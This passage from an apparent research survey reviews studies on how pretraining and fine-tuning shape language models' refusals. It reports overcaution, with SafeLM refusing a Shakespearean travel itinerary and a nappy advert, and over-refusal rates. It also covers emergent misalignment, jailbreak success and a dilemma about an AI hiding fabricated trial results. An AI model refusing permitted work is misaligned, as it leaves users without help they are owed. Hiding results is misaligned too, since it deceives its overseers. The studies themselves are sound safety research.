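In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trace ordinary refusals, but only to fine-tuning examples. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse. They measured its tendency to refuse by the log-probability of "I can't" at the start of a reply, which is how about 88% of its refusals begin.

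They searched 200 examples. Half paired harmful requests with refusals from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, the dataset that Kim and Kim used, with "I can't provide this." added to the start of each refusal. The other half paired harmless requests with helpful answers. Meta's model had not been fine-tuned on these examples. The researchers estimated what one further training step on each example would do, so the results can't show where the model's existing refusals came from.

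To make the effects easier to interpret, the researchers built a simple stand-in for the model's decision. It predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 internal features, each with its own weight, and they measured how each training example would change those weights. The stand-in is crude, since its predictions of whether the model would refuse were correct for 69.6% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

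Single training examples often affected unrelated subjects. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusing, as intended. It also strengthened the link for requests that characterise religious and ethnic groups, and weakened it for questions about copyright permission. Training the model to refuse a question about sexual anatomy mainly affected a feature for harmless requests for information. Such side effects could contribute to over-refusal.

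Habibi and colleagues then retrained the model without the examples that seemed to miss their target. They removed examples selected by an automatic rule in one version and by human reviewers using the method's output in another. A separate model judged the replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Further training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
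|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Examples removed by automatic rule | 96 | 36 |
| Examples removed by reviewers | 96 | 28 |

Removing the examples the reviewers chose prevented ten unnecessary refusals, but the model also missed one harmful request. The researchers didn't compare this with removing the same number of examples at random, and they trained each version only once. Removing examples also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which could explain some of the improvement. Fine-tuning on just 200 examples, half of them with the same opening, had a much larger effect, raising the number of harmless requests refused from 4 to 38.

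### Villains and missing refusals

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave much more widely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in four open models by fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Compared with versions trained on good advice, the misaligned models had stronger features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weaker ones for refusing, safety and being an assistant.

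Refusal and the assistant's identity therefore weakened together, as expected if refusing is part of the persona. Strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening one for warnings about safety and consent cut them from 21% to 2.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures cover only answers to open-ended questions, so they don't show whether the models also resumed refusing harmful requests.

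To find where the harmful features might have come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated them. The pages came from Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3, because the developers of the four models haven't released their own. The highest-ranked pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The researchers ranked pages only for the 23 features that caused misalignment, not for the refusal features. The same method could show whether policy pages, service replies or chatbot transcripts activate the refusal features most strongly.

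Such a ranking still couldn't establish a cause, because a page can activate a feature that the model learned elsewhere. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of the human-written pages, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration, 10.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random pages. Both the subject and the form of the training text therefore mattered. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant role, and that a short question and answer may do this more efficiently than a web page.

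### Retraining without the documents

The direct way to test an attribution is to remove the documents it identifies and retrain the model. To check its own method, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared removing examples chosen by influence functions with removing examples chosen by another attribution method or at random. The researchers retrained a model five times for each selection method, with the data in a different order each time. Random removal shows how much any loss of data matters, and the repeated runs show how much results vary by chance.

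To study refusals, the original and edited models would also need the same post-training. If the edited model then apologised less but refused just as many harmful requests, that would mean the missing text had shaped the wording of refusals but not the decision to refuse. If it refused fewer harmful requests but just as many harmless ones, that would mean the text had helped the original model recognise harm or connect harm with refusing.

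Removing the top few hundred documents would probably change very little, since thousands of similar ones would remain. Researchers would have to remove a whole category, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with nearly all writing about AI. They can also add text instead, which makes the change easier to control.

No study seems to have used any of these methods to trace an assistant's refusals of harmful requests to customer-service scripts or policy pages. Olmo 3 would be a good place to start because its training data is public.

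## Adding refusals to pretraining on purpose

Several research groups have added refusals, or related material such as warnings and explanations of harm, to pretraining text on purpose. They were trying to make models safer, not to test where refusals come from, so they usually changed several things at once and mostly counted harmful replies rather than refusals. Their results still show what such text does to a model more directly than any corpus search. *Alignment Pretraining* took a similar approach, but its documents were about an AI's own conduct, while these methods deal mainly with harmful requests and harmful web pages.

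### Turning harmful web pages into refusals

*Safety Pretraining* trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus built around educational web pages. Two classifiers scored each page for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were. A Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, talks or conversations that put the harmful material in context. For example, it turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

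The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues for a dataset called RefuseWeb. One speaker asks for something harmful, based on the page, and the other refuses. According to the instructions for writing the dialogues, the second speaker should acknowledge the request without judging the person, say clearly that they cannot help, explain the problem briefly, suggest an alternative where possible and stay respectful. The researchers also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and roles, such as "student" and "teacher", so the model learned refusing partly as something people do.

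A Llama model then turned the dialogues into articles for a second dataset, Moral Education. The articles explain the same principles without showing a request or a refusal.

Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful pages so that the model would learn to expect the tag near harmful text. A method called SafeBeam uses this learned association when the model writes. It keeps several possible continuations, estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half where the tag is most likely. It then continues with the most probable of the rest.

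### How much the refusals contribute

Together, these methods cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers measured both rates after fine-tuning the finished assistants on maths problems, because such training often weakens safety tuning. Before that step, every version, including the one pretrained on ordinary text, gave harmful replies to almost none of the requests, so ordinary post-training was enough to stop the models from complying with plain harmful requests.

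The researchers added the methods step by step and measured each version after the maths training.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The refusals cut the success rate by 8.5 percentage points, about a quarter of what remained. The rewritten pages cut it by 10.2 points and moral education by 5.1, although *Safety Pretraining* describes moral education as bringing the largest gain. Adding the methods in a different order might have given different figures, since each could prevent only the harmful replies that the earlier ones had missed.

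The refusals may have helped because of their subject matter rather than because they were refusals. They came from pages that scored 4 or 5, which the two previous versions had left out entirely, so they also introduced text on the most dangerous subjects. Removing all the harmful pages had made the model less safe, which suggests that some exposure to those subjects helps by itself. Training on neutral articles about the same subjects would have been a useful comparison.

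Before any safety tuning, the safety-pretrained base model completed 11% of unsafe prompts with harmful text, compared with 44% for the ordinary base model. The safety-pretrained model didn't necessarily refuse the other 89%.

### Over-refusal

Training on so many refusals might make a model refuse harmless requests too. The researchers tested this with 300 harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects and found no loss of helpfulness, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss.

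*Beyond Safe Data* reports severe over-refusal in its tests of the released model, SafeLM. One user asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style and without commas. SafeLM apologised and refused, explaining that a Shakespearean style was not a culturally appropriate way to plan a trip, and suggested planning it more appropriately. Another user asked for an advertisement for a comfortable nappy. SafeLM declined to promote children's products but offered parenting tips.

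Both replies state an inability, explain it and offer an alternative, as RefuseWeb's instructions describe, although neither request contained anything to refuse. On 300 ordinary requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for a model with no safety text in its pretraining. But the two models also had different fine-tuning, and fine-tuning examples often have the same form as these replies.

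Errors in choosing the source pages may have contributed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) scored a different corpus with a classifier from the SafeLM project, then had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 pages that the classifier had put in the worst category. Claude judged that only 2.7% belonged there and that 61% were harmless. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and domain registration records. If the scores behind RefuseWeb were similarly unreliable, many of its dialogues were based on harmless pages, and the model writing them had to find something to object to. Taking the higher of two scores would have made such errors more likely.

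However, fine-tuning seems to explain more of the problem. In Minder and colleagues' tests, the released SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they fine-tuned its base model themselves, the figure fell to 17.3%. Their own models of the same size, pretrained without RefuseWeb dialogues, refused 13.6–17.2% after the same fine-tuning. More attacks also succeeded against the retuned SafeLM, so some of the original's apparent safety may have come from refusing too readily.

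Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that refusals in pretraining aren't the main cause of over-refusal. They introduced the *Safety Pretraining* text at different points in models' pretraining. Models that received it from the start, or after 20% of pretraining, complied with slightly more harmless requests than those that received it later or never. Starting earlier exposes a model to more refusals in total, so if refusals caused over-refusal, these models should have complied with fewer.

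### Labels that make a model stop

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding labels to pretraining documents instead of written refusals. The researchers split the documents into segments of about 100 words and used a small classifier to identify the harmful ones. They inserted the label "Safe" after each harmless segment. If a segment was harmful, they inserted "Unsafe" and the type of harm, followed by a marker that ends the text. The model therefore learned to check what it had just written and to stop if the text was harmful.

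In base models with 1.7 billion parameters, the labels reduced harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92%. A version that added a short hint connecting each segment to the next reduced them to 1.01%. Some of this improvement probably comes from replies that end before they contain anything useful. In one test, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the opening of a guide to breaking into a car. The model wrote a little about making a wedge, labelled the text as describing a nonviolent illegal act, and stopped. This refusal included no apology, reason or alternative.

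The labels helped the finished assistant only when fine-tuning used them too. The table shows how often models gave harmful replies when the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

| Labels in pretraining | Labels in fine-tuning | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64% |
| Yes | No | 65% |
| No | Yes | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 7% |

The researchers attribute the result in the second row to the difference between pretraining text and fine-tuning examples. Labeling both cut harmful replies by more than half compared with labeling only the fine-tuning examples. This partly fits the selection hypothesis, since fine-tuning could use the habit from pretraining or leave it unused. But fine-tuning taught most of the habit on its own.

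The researchers also tested whether removing or rewriting harmful text would make the labels unnecessary. They invented a set of drugs and their effects, and trained small models on text about them. A model could reverse a harmless statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" into a harmful one, "to cause heart failure, use drug B." Even after the researchers removed every harmful statement from the training text, up to 31% of requests for one succeeded when they supplied the start of the reply. When they instead rewrote those statements as warnings, the rate was 43%. Adding labels to the filtered text brought it down to 8%. A model can evidently work out harmful answers from harmless text, so it still has to learn not to give them.

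### One character from the start

Minder and colleagues began building the assistant's character at the start of pretraining. They had a Qwen model add a short comment to about a tenth of the pages in their corpus. Roughly half of these pages were flagged as harmful, and the rest were harmless. Each comment responds in the first person to the part of the page before it and cites relevant articles from a constitution that covers subjects such as dignity, honesty and harm. A special marker introduces each comment and, later, the assistant's replies. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

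The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One received comments throughout pretraining, one only during midtraining, and one during both. Two others received no comments, and one of these trained without the harmful pages. All five then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant wrote in the same voice as the comments. A tenth of these conversations had safety prompts.

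All three models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, and over-refusal stayed similar. Adding comments only in midtraining worked at least as well against jailbreaks as adding them throughout pretraining. The models differed mostly on more elaborate attacks. They hardly differed on plain harmful requests, because fewer than 1% of those in AdvBench succeeded on average.

Results differed on moral dilemmas involving AI. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model with comments in midtraining. The gap was about 4 points in smaller models with less training. The model with midtraining comments did no better than one with ordinary pretraining.

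Two further tests suggest that these models learned to refuse separately from learning values:

- When Minder and colleagues increased the share of safety prompts in fine-tuning, jailbreaks became much less successful, with most of the gain coming by the time the share reached 5%. Choices in the dilemmas barely changed.
- When they removed each model's refusal direction, all the models became easy to jailbreak, but those with comments throughout pretraining still made the best choices in the dilemmas.

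These models seem to get their values mainly from pretraining and their tendency to refuse mainly from fine-tuning. If refusing were simply part of a good character, removing it should have damaged that character more.

Pretraining and fine-tuning had to match here too. Jailbreaks succeeded 39% of the time against the model with comments in both stages when its fine-tuning answers came from the original datasets, and 12% of the time when they came from the commenting character.

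The assistant still learned some of its character from pretraining alone. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited such articles at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model pretrained without comments never did.

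### Examples, explanations and characters

These methods use different kinds of text, so their overall results can't show whether examples of refusing work better than explanations or a consistent character. The closest comparison comes from Minder and colleagues, who replaced the usual comments with first-person reasons for refusing in one version of their smaller models. That version made better choices in the dilemmas than the one with the usual comments, but it followed the constitution less well and was easier to jailbreak.

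The voice of the comments also mattered. Models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries of the page were about as likely to follow the constitution as a model trained without comments, and only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. Commenting only on harmful pages also worked less well than commenting on both harmful and harmless ones. This fits the idea that the model learns about a speaker, since a character who appears only beside harmful text shows little about how to treat an ordinary question. But these models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, and the reported margins of error don't cover chance differences between training runs.

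Model spec midtraining, a method from 2026, trains a model between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents that state the rules for its behaviour and the reasons behind them. This can change what the model learns from later examples. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution for a similar purpose.

The three invented characters from the persona selection example show how this could work. Suppose the documents raise the probability of the careful professional from 50% to 90% and leave the support agent and the moralizing machine at 5% each. The expected refusal rate for harmless questions that sound alarming then falls from 18% to about 5%. If all three characters are equally likely to write a bare "I can't help with that", later training on that reply doesn't change these probabilities, however many examples the developers use.

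Fine-tuning examples that cite company policy change the result. In the earlier example, each such reply multiplied the odds of the support agent over the professional by six, so two would be enough to overcome the 18 to 1 odds in the professional's favor. If real training works at all like this, explanations should matter most when the later refusals don't make their reasons clear.

### When to add the text

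Sam and colleagues trained models that first saw the *Safety Pretraining* text at the beginning of pretraining, after 20%, after 60% or never. Until that point, the models trained only on safe pages. With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw the text after 20% or 60% produced the fewest harmful completions, and the one that never saw it produced the most. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning, which included safety examples. With SafeBeam, including the text from the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn which text the harm tag marks.

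The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns about safety, but they didn't test this explanation. Starting earlier gave a model more safety text in total, so quantity alone can't explain why starting in the middle worked best. Chance differences between pretraining runs might explain it. The experiment introduced refusals, rewritten pages and moral education together, so it can't show the best time to introduce refusals alone.

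Starting the safety text earlier did help the models represent harm. Simple classifiers that Sam and colleagues trained on the models' activations distinguished safe from unsafe text more accurately the earlier the safety text began, especially when it included harm tags. Together with Minder and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests fairly late in pretraining, but that its values and its recognition of harm benefit from an earlier start. A more precise test would add the same number of refusals at different times and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged.

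## How much of pretraining's influence survives later training

Most assistants first learn to refuse in supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages reward helpful answers or correct mathematics, and they can weaken refusals as a side effect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The model refused 85% of plainly worded harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning and 77% after preference optimization. Over the same stage, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 56% to 69%.

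Refusal erosion is the drop in a model's refusal rate over a later training stage:

erosion = R(after fine-tuning) − R(after the later stage)

R is the percentage of a set of requests that the model refuses, so OLMo 2 1B's erosion was about 8 percentage points. Two models could refuse equally often after fine-tuning, but their refusal rates could then erode at different speeds because of what they trained on before fine-tuning. Anyone who tested them only right after fine-tuning would miss that influence.

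### One model with six endings

Lu and colleagues looked for such an influence in six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had trained on only 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, and varied only this added text. Two copies got web pages, one from FineWeb's educational version and the other from DCLM. A third got mathematical web pages, and a fourth got synthetic textbook material. The fifth got what the researchers call normative text, which includes OpenAI's published rules for its models, writing about AI alignment, and surveys of people's values. The sixth got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and criticism or revisions of those drafts.

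The researchers then gave all six the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and preference optimization for helpfulness on 60,000 pairs of answers. They ran it three times with different random seeds.

After fine-tuning, the copy whose pretraining ended on educational web pages refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the copy whose pretraining ended on safety text refused 88.2%. Preference optimization then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 points for the safety copy. The table shows the drop in percentage points on each test set and includes a copy that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

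| Harmful requests from | No extra text | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety copy refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the web copy at the start but more at the end, 64% compared with 57%. About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appeared in the safety text, so the researchers left those out. Extra web text also reduced erosion, by 5.6 points, so some of the safety copy's advantage over the copy with no extra text came simply from more training.

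The result only partly fits each hypothesis. Fine-tuning left almost no difference between the copies, as the construction hypothesis predicts, but preference optimization then brought one out. The last stretch of pretraining affected how well the refusals lasted.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues rewarded the web and safety copies only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task about equally well, answering 59% of problems correctly, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively. When the researchers repeated the preference experiment with an early checkpoint of Pythia, the web copy lost 25.3 points and the safety copy 10.5.

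### Refusal phrases in the last stretch

If an assistant's refusals depend on templates from pretraining, a model that has just trained on many refusal phrases should retain its refusals best. To check what the six texts contained, Lu and colleagues sampled 4,000 documents from each and searched them for five kinds of wording: stock assistant refusals, safety and policy vocabulary, harmful subjects, cautious hedging, and criticism of unsafe replies. They recorded the share of documents that matched each kind.

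The normative text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but didn't consistently protect refusals. The copy trained on it lost slightly less refusal than the web copy on AdvBench and XSTest, but more on BeaverTails. The DCLM pages didn't protect refusals either, though they also contained a noticeable number of stock refusals, as one might expect from a filter that favours text resembling chatbot conversations. Of the six texts, DCLM is probably the closest to a modern web corpus.

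This is the most direct evidence so far against a simple version of the template idea, but the evidence is limited. A document can contain "I'm sorry" without refusing a harmful request. All six copies also learned their wording from the same fine-tuning examples, so a few more templates may have added nothing. And the experiment can't show what effect the templates in the first 49 billion tokens had, because every copy had trained on them.

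Lu and colleagues suggest that the safety text worked because it connected harmful situations with reasons for objecting to them. The textbook material complicates this explanation because it wasn't safety text but still protected refusals strongly on XSTest, somewhat on BeaverTails and weakly on AdvBench. After preference optimization, the copy trained on the textbook material didn't differ significantly from the safety copy in its overall refusal rate.

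The researchers found no clear mechanism. Preference optimization changed the parameters of the web and safety copies by almost exactly the same amount, and activations along the refusal direction didn't cleanly separate the two. Results on tests of sycophancy and other persona traits depended on the scoring method, so there is no good evidence that the safety text gave the model a different character.

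### When the text comes and how much there is

To test whether timing mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the DCLM pages and the safety text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, refusal fell by 20.9 points in the copy that ended on safety text and by 35.9 points in the copy that ended on DCLM pages, so another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the protection.

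In one experiment in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) post-trained small models on text about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Models that had already trained on part of the music text during pretraining were no better at predicting it straight after post-training, but they forgot less of it during the chemistry stage. Moving some of the music text into pretraining improved retention even when the total amount stayed the same.

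Both experiments found that models can look equal after post-training and still differ in how much they retain. Their results on timing may differ because Feng and colleagues mixed the music text into general pretraining, whereas Lu and colleagues put the safety text in one block, followed by a block of other text. Feng and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, which may not follow the same pattern as refusal.

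The amount of safety text relative to earlier training matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues kept the last stretch at 500 million tokens but started from later checkpoints:

| Tokens before the last stretch | Last stretch as a share of these | Reduction in erosion from safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

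The 3.0 points had a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so the true difference could be zero. Shortening the last stretch at the 49-billion-token checkpoint gave somewhat clearer results. In those runs, 50 million tokens of safety text still had an effect, but 5 million had almost none.

For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a 1% share would be 40 billion tokens. The Tulu 3 dialogues in Olmo 3's midtraining data fell far short of that share, and other training data came after them. If the results for the smaller model apply to Olmo 3, those dialogues probably did little to preserve its refusals.

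More pretraining may itself help refusals survive later training. After preference optimization, the web copy still refused an average of 85% of harmful requests when it started from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint, compared with 57% when it started from the early checkpoint.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The safety copy also kept unwanted refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline requests that models often refuse, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web copy's. On four sets of harmful requests, the difference averaged only 8.3 points. The safety text evidently preserved a general tendency to refuse more than an ability to judge which requests to refuse. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were.

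In the Pythia experiment, both copies refused about 38% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, although the safety copy kept more of its refusals of harmful requests. Safety text therefore doesn't always increase over-refusal. In the OLMo experiments, safety text came with a small loss of general ability, about 0.9 points averaged over four multiple-choice tests. This loss was already present before preference optimization.

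### Chance differences between pretraining runs

Lu and colleagues' copies shared most of their pretraining. Chang and colleagues compared models pretrained entirely separately, to find out how much a finished model's refusals depend on its corpus and how much on chance. They used 75 base models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 corpora. The three models for each corpus started from different random parameters and trained on the same text in different orders. Chang and colleagues then gave each base model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 finished models.

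The researchers collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 difficult harmful requests. This gave every model a refusal pattern, a list of how often it refused each request. They then measured how closely the patterns of each pair of models correlated. Because 20 replies give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate, they corrected the correlation *r* for sampling noise:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

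Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' patterns, estimated by comparing one half of each model's replies with the other.

Finished models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same corpus and 0.779 for models from different corpora. Changing the run therefore changed the pattern much more than also changing the corpus did. The order was the same for all 25 corpora. On one corpus, the researchers replaced the safety examples in post-training with examples from other public datasets. This barely changed the gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only a corpus.

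Even an exact repeat of pretraining doesn't reproduce the pattern. Chang and colleagues retrained one base model twice with the same starting parameters and the same text in the same order. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. When the researchers compared such runs step by step, the parameters differed after the first step. After post-training, models from the original and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different runs on that corpus and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a run.

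Some of the difference between runs is visible along the refusal direction. For each request, the researchers measured how far a model's activations lay along its own refusal direction, then adjusted them to match the relative position in a model from another run. Changing this one number per request made the first model's refusal pattern more like the second's, closing 49% of the gap between the two kinds of correlation. Assigning the numbers to the wrong requests made the patterns less alike.

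### Which requests and how often

The corpus matters more for how often a model refuses than for which requests it refuses. Chang and colleagues estimated that the corpus explains 49% of the variance in models' overall rates of failing to refuse, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the post-training examples 19%.

The table shows how this can be true when the corpus has so little effect on the pattern. It gives invented refusal rates for three models on four requests.

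| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Model B's refusal rate is ten points lower than Model A's on every request, but their rates across requests have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores differences in the average. Model C refuses as often as Model A overall, but their rates across requests have a correlation of only 0.6. Changing the corpus seems to have an effect more like the difference between A and B, while a new pretraining run seems to have one more like the difference between A and C.

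The correlations also give a rough breakdown of the pattern. If each refusal rate is the sum of independent contributions from the corpus, the run, the order of the post-training examples and whatever all the models share, then the correlation between two models is the fraction of the variance they have in common. The last column gives Chang and colleagues' estimates for the overall rate.

| Source of variation | Which requests a model refuses | How often it refuses overall |
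|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 78% | – |
| Corpus | 3% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17% | 32% |
| Order of post-training examples | 2% | 19% |

The estimate of 49% for the corpus's share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. With a different automatic judge, the corpus's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. For harmless requests, the corpus explained 12% of the variance and the run 72%. The variation being explained was also fairly small, since the averages for the 25 corpora had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points.

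A base model can have a lasting influence on an assistant's refusals even if its pretraining text isn't the cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a parallel outside safety, where models' cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. But researchers can't tell how much of a base model's influence comes from its corpus and how much from chance unless they repeat the pretraining on the same text.

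The pretraining corpus leaves some trace in a model's refusal pattern. Given that pattern and one reference pattern for each of the 75 pretraining runs, Chang and colleagues identified the right run every time. For models from unfamiliar runs, they correctly identified the corpus for 24 of 50, compared with about two expected from guessing.

The 3% also doesn't measure the whole influence of pretraining text. All 25 corpora consist largely of web text and presumably contain apologies, excuses and statements of policy. If a model learns something about refusing from material in every corpus, that effect is part of the 78% that all models share, along with the effects of identical safety tuning and of some requests being easier to recognise as harmful.

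### What changing the corpus did

Some of the 25 corpora are edited versions of others, so comparing them roughly tests the effect of particular kinds of text. Dolma 1.7, an open corpus, has a version without Reddit, where people often turn each other down in ordinary language. Models trained on the full corpus refused 45.5% of the difficult requests, according to the automatic judge, and models trained without Reddit refused 46.2%. Models trained without Flan, a collection of instruction examples, refused 49.2%. The average for each corpus has a standard error of about two points, so even the difference for Flan could easily be due to chance.

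The lowest refusal rate, 33.6%, came from DCLM pages filtered to keep only the top 3% for educational value. This would fit the idea that models learn from everyday refusals, which such filters probably remove. But a looser filter that kept the top 10% gave 47.7%, about the average for all the corpora. The judge missed many refusals, so these figures are better for comparing corpora than for estimating how often the models refused.

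Chang and colleagues found that comparing just one model from each of two corpora put the corpora in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the averages for all six models from each. A single model's refusal rate had a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate for its corpus, about as large as the typical difference between corpora. Using three base models per corpus reduced the standard error to 2.0 points. *Alignment Pretraining* and other experiments that pretrain each version only once can't reduce the error this way.

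Lu and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem because their copies share the first 49 billion tokens of a single run. But they varied the random seed only in post-training and testing, so the margins of error don't include chance differences that arose in the last 500 million tokens. An 8-point gap between two entirely separate models wouldn't be very surprising, but the repeated results with Pythia and with the two orders of text make chance a less likely explanation here.

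Randomness in fine-tuning can also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the Dolly answers several times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

### Larger models and longer post-training

Both main experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run had a similar effect at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but that is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the pretraining of a large model also takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips.

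Some evidence suggests that larger models keep what they learned before post-training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful, self-interested actions. One was only fine-tuned, while the other was first midtrained on documents about the intended behaviour. After more fine-tuning on ordinary examples, the version without midtraining lost up to 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained version lost up to 39%. They ran the comparison once, and it didn't measure refusals.

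Traces of individual documents can also last. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applied the same official post-training to OLMo 2 models that had or hadn't trained on certain documents during midtraining, then compared them. For documents seen only once, about nine-tenths of the raw difference between the models remained. This finding is about memory of particular texts, which could survive even if habits learned from them did not.

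The post-training in these experiments was also light by the standards of leading laboratories. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used a model about the size of o4-mini and 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. After extensive reasoning training, the documents' effects remained on questions close to their content but mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. If the model's pretraining used a few trillion tokens, the added documents made up about 0.01% of the total. Lu and colleagues also found almost no effect at that share.

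Commercial models may be less likely to lose many of their refusals in later training. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported in a June 2026 post that they had given the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. These models scored much like the finished products on tests of over-refusal and unsafe replies. The later stages of Gemini's training therefore seem to cause little net loss of refusals, perhaps because they include safety examples too. In that case, safety text at the end of pretraining would have little erosion to prevent.
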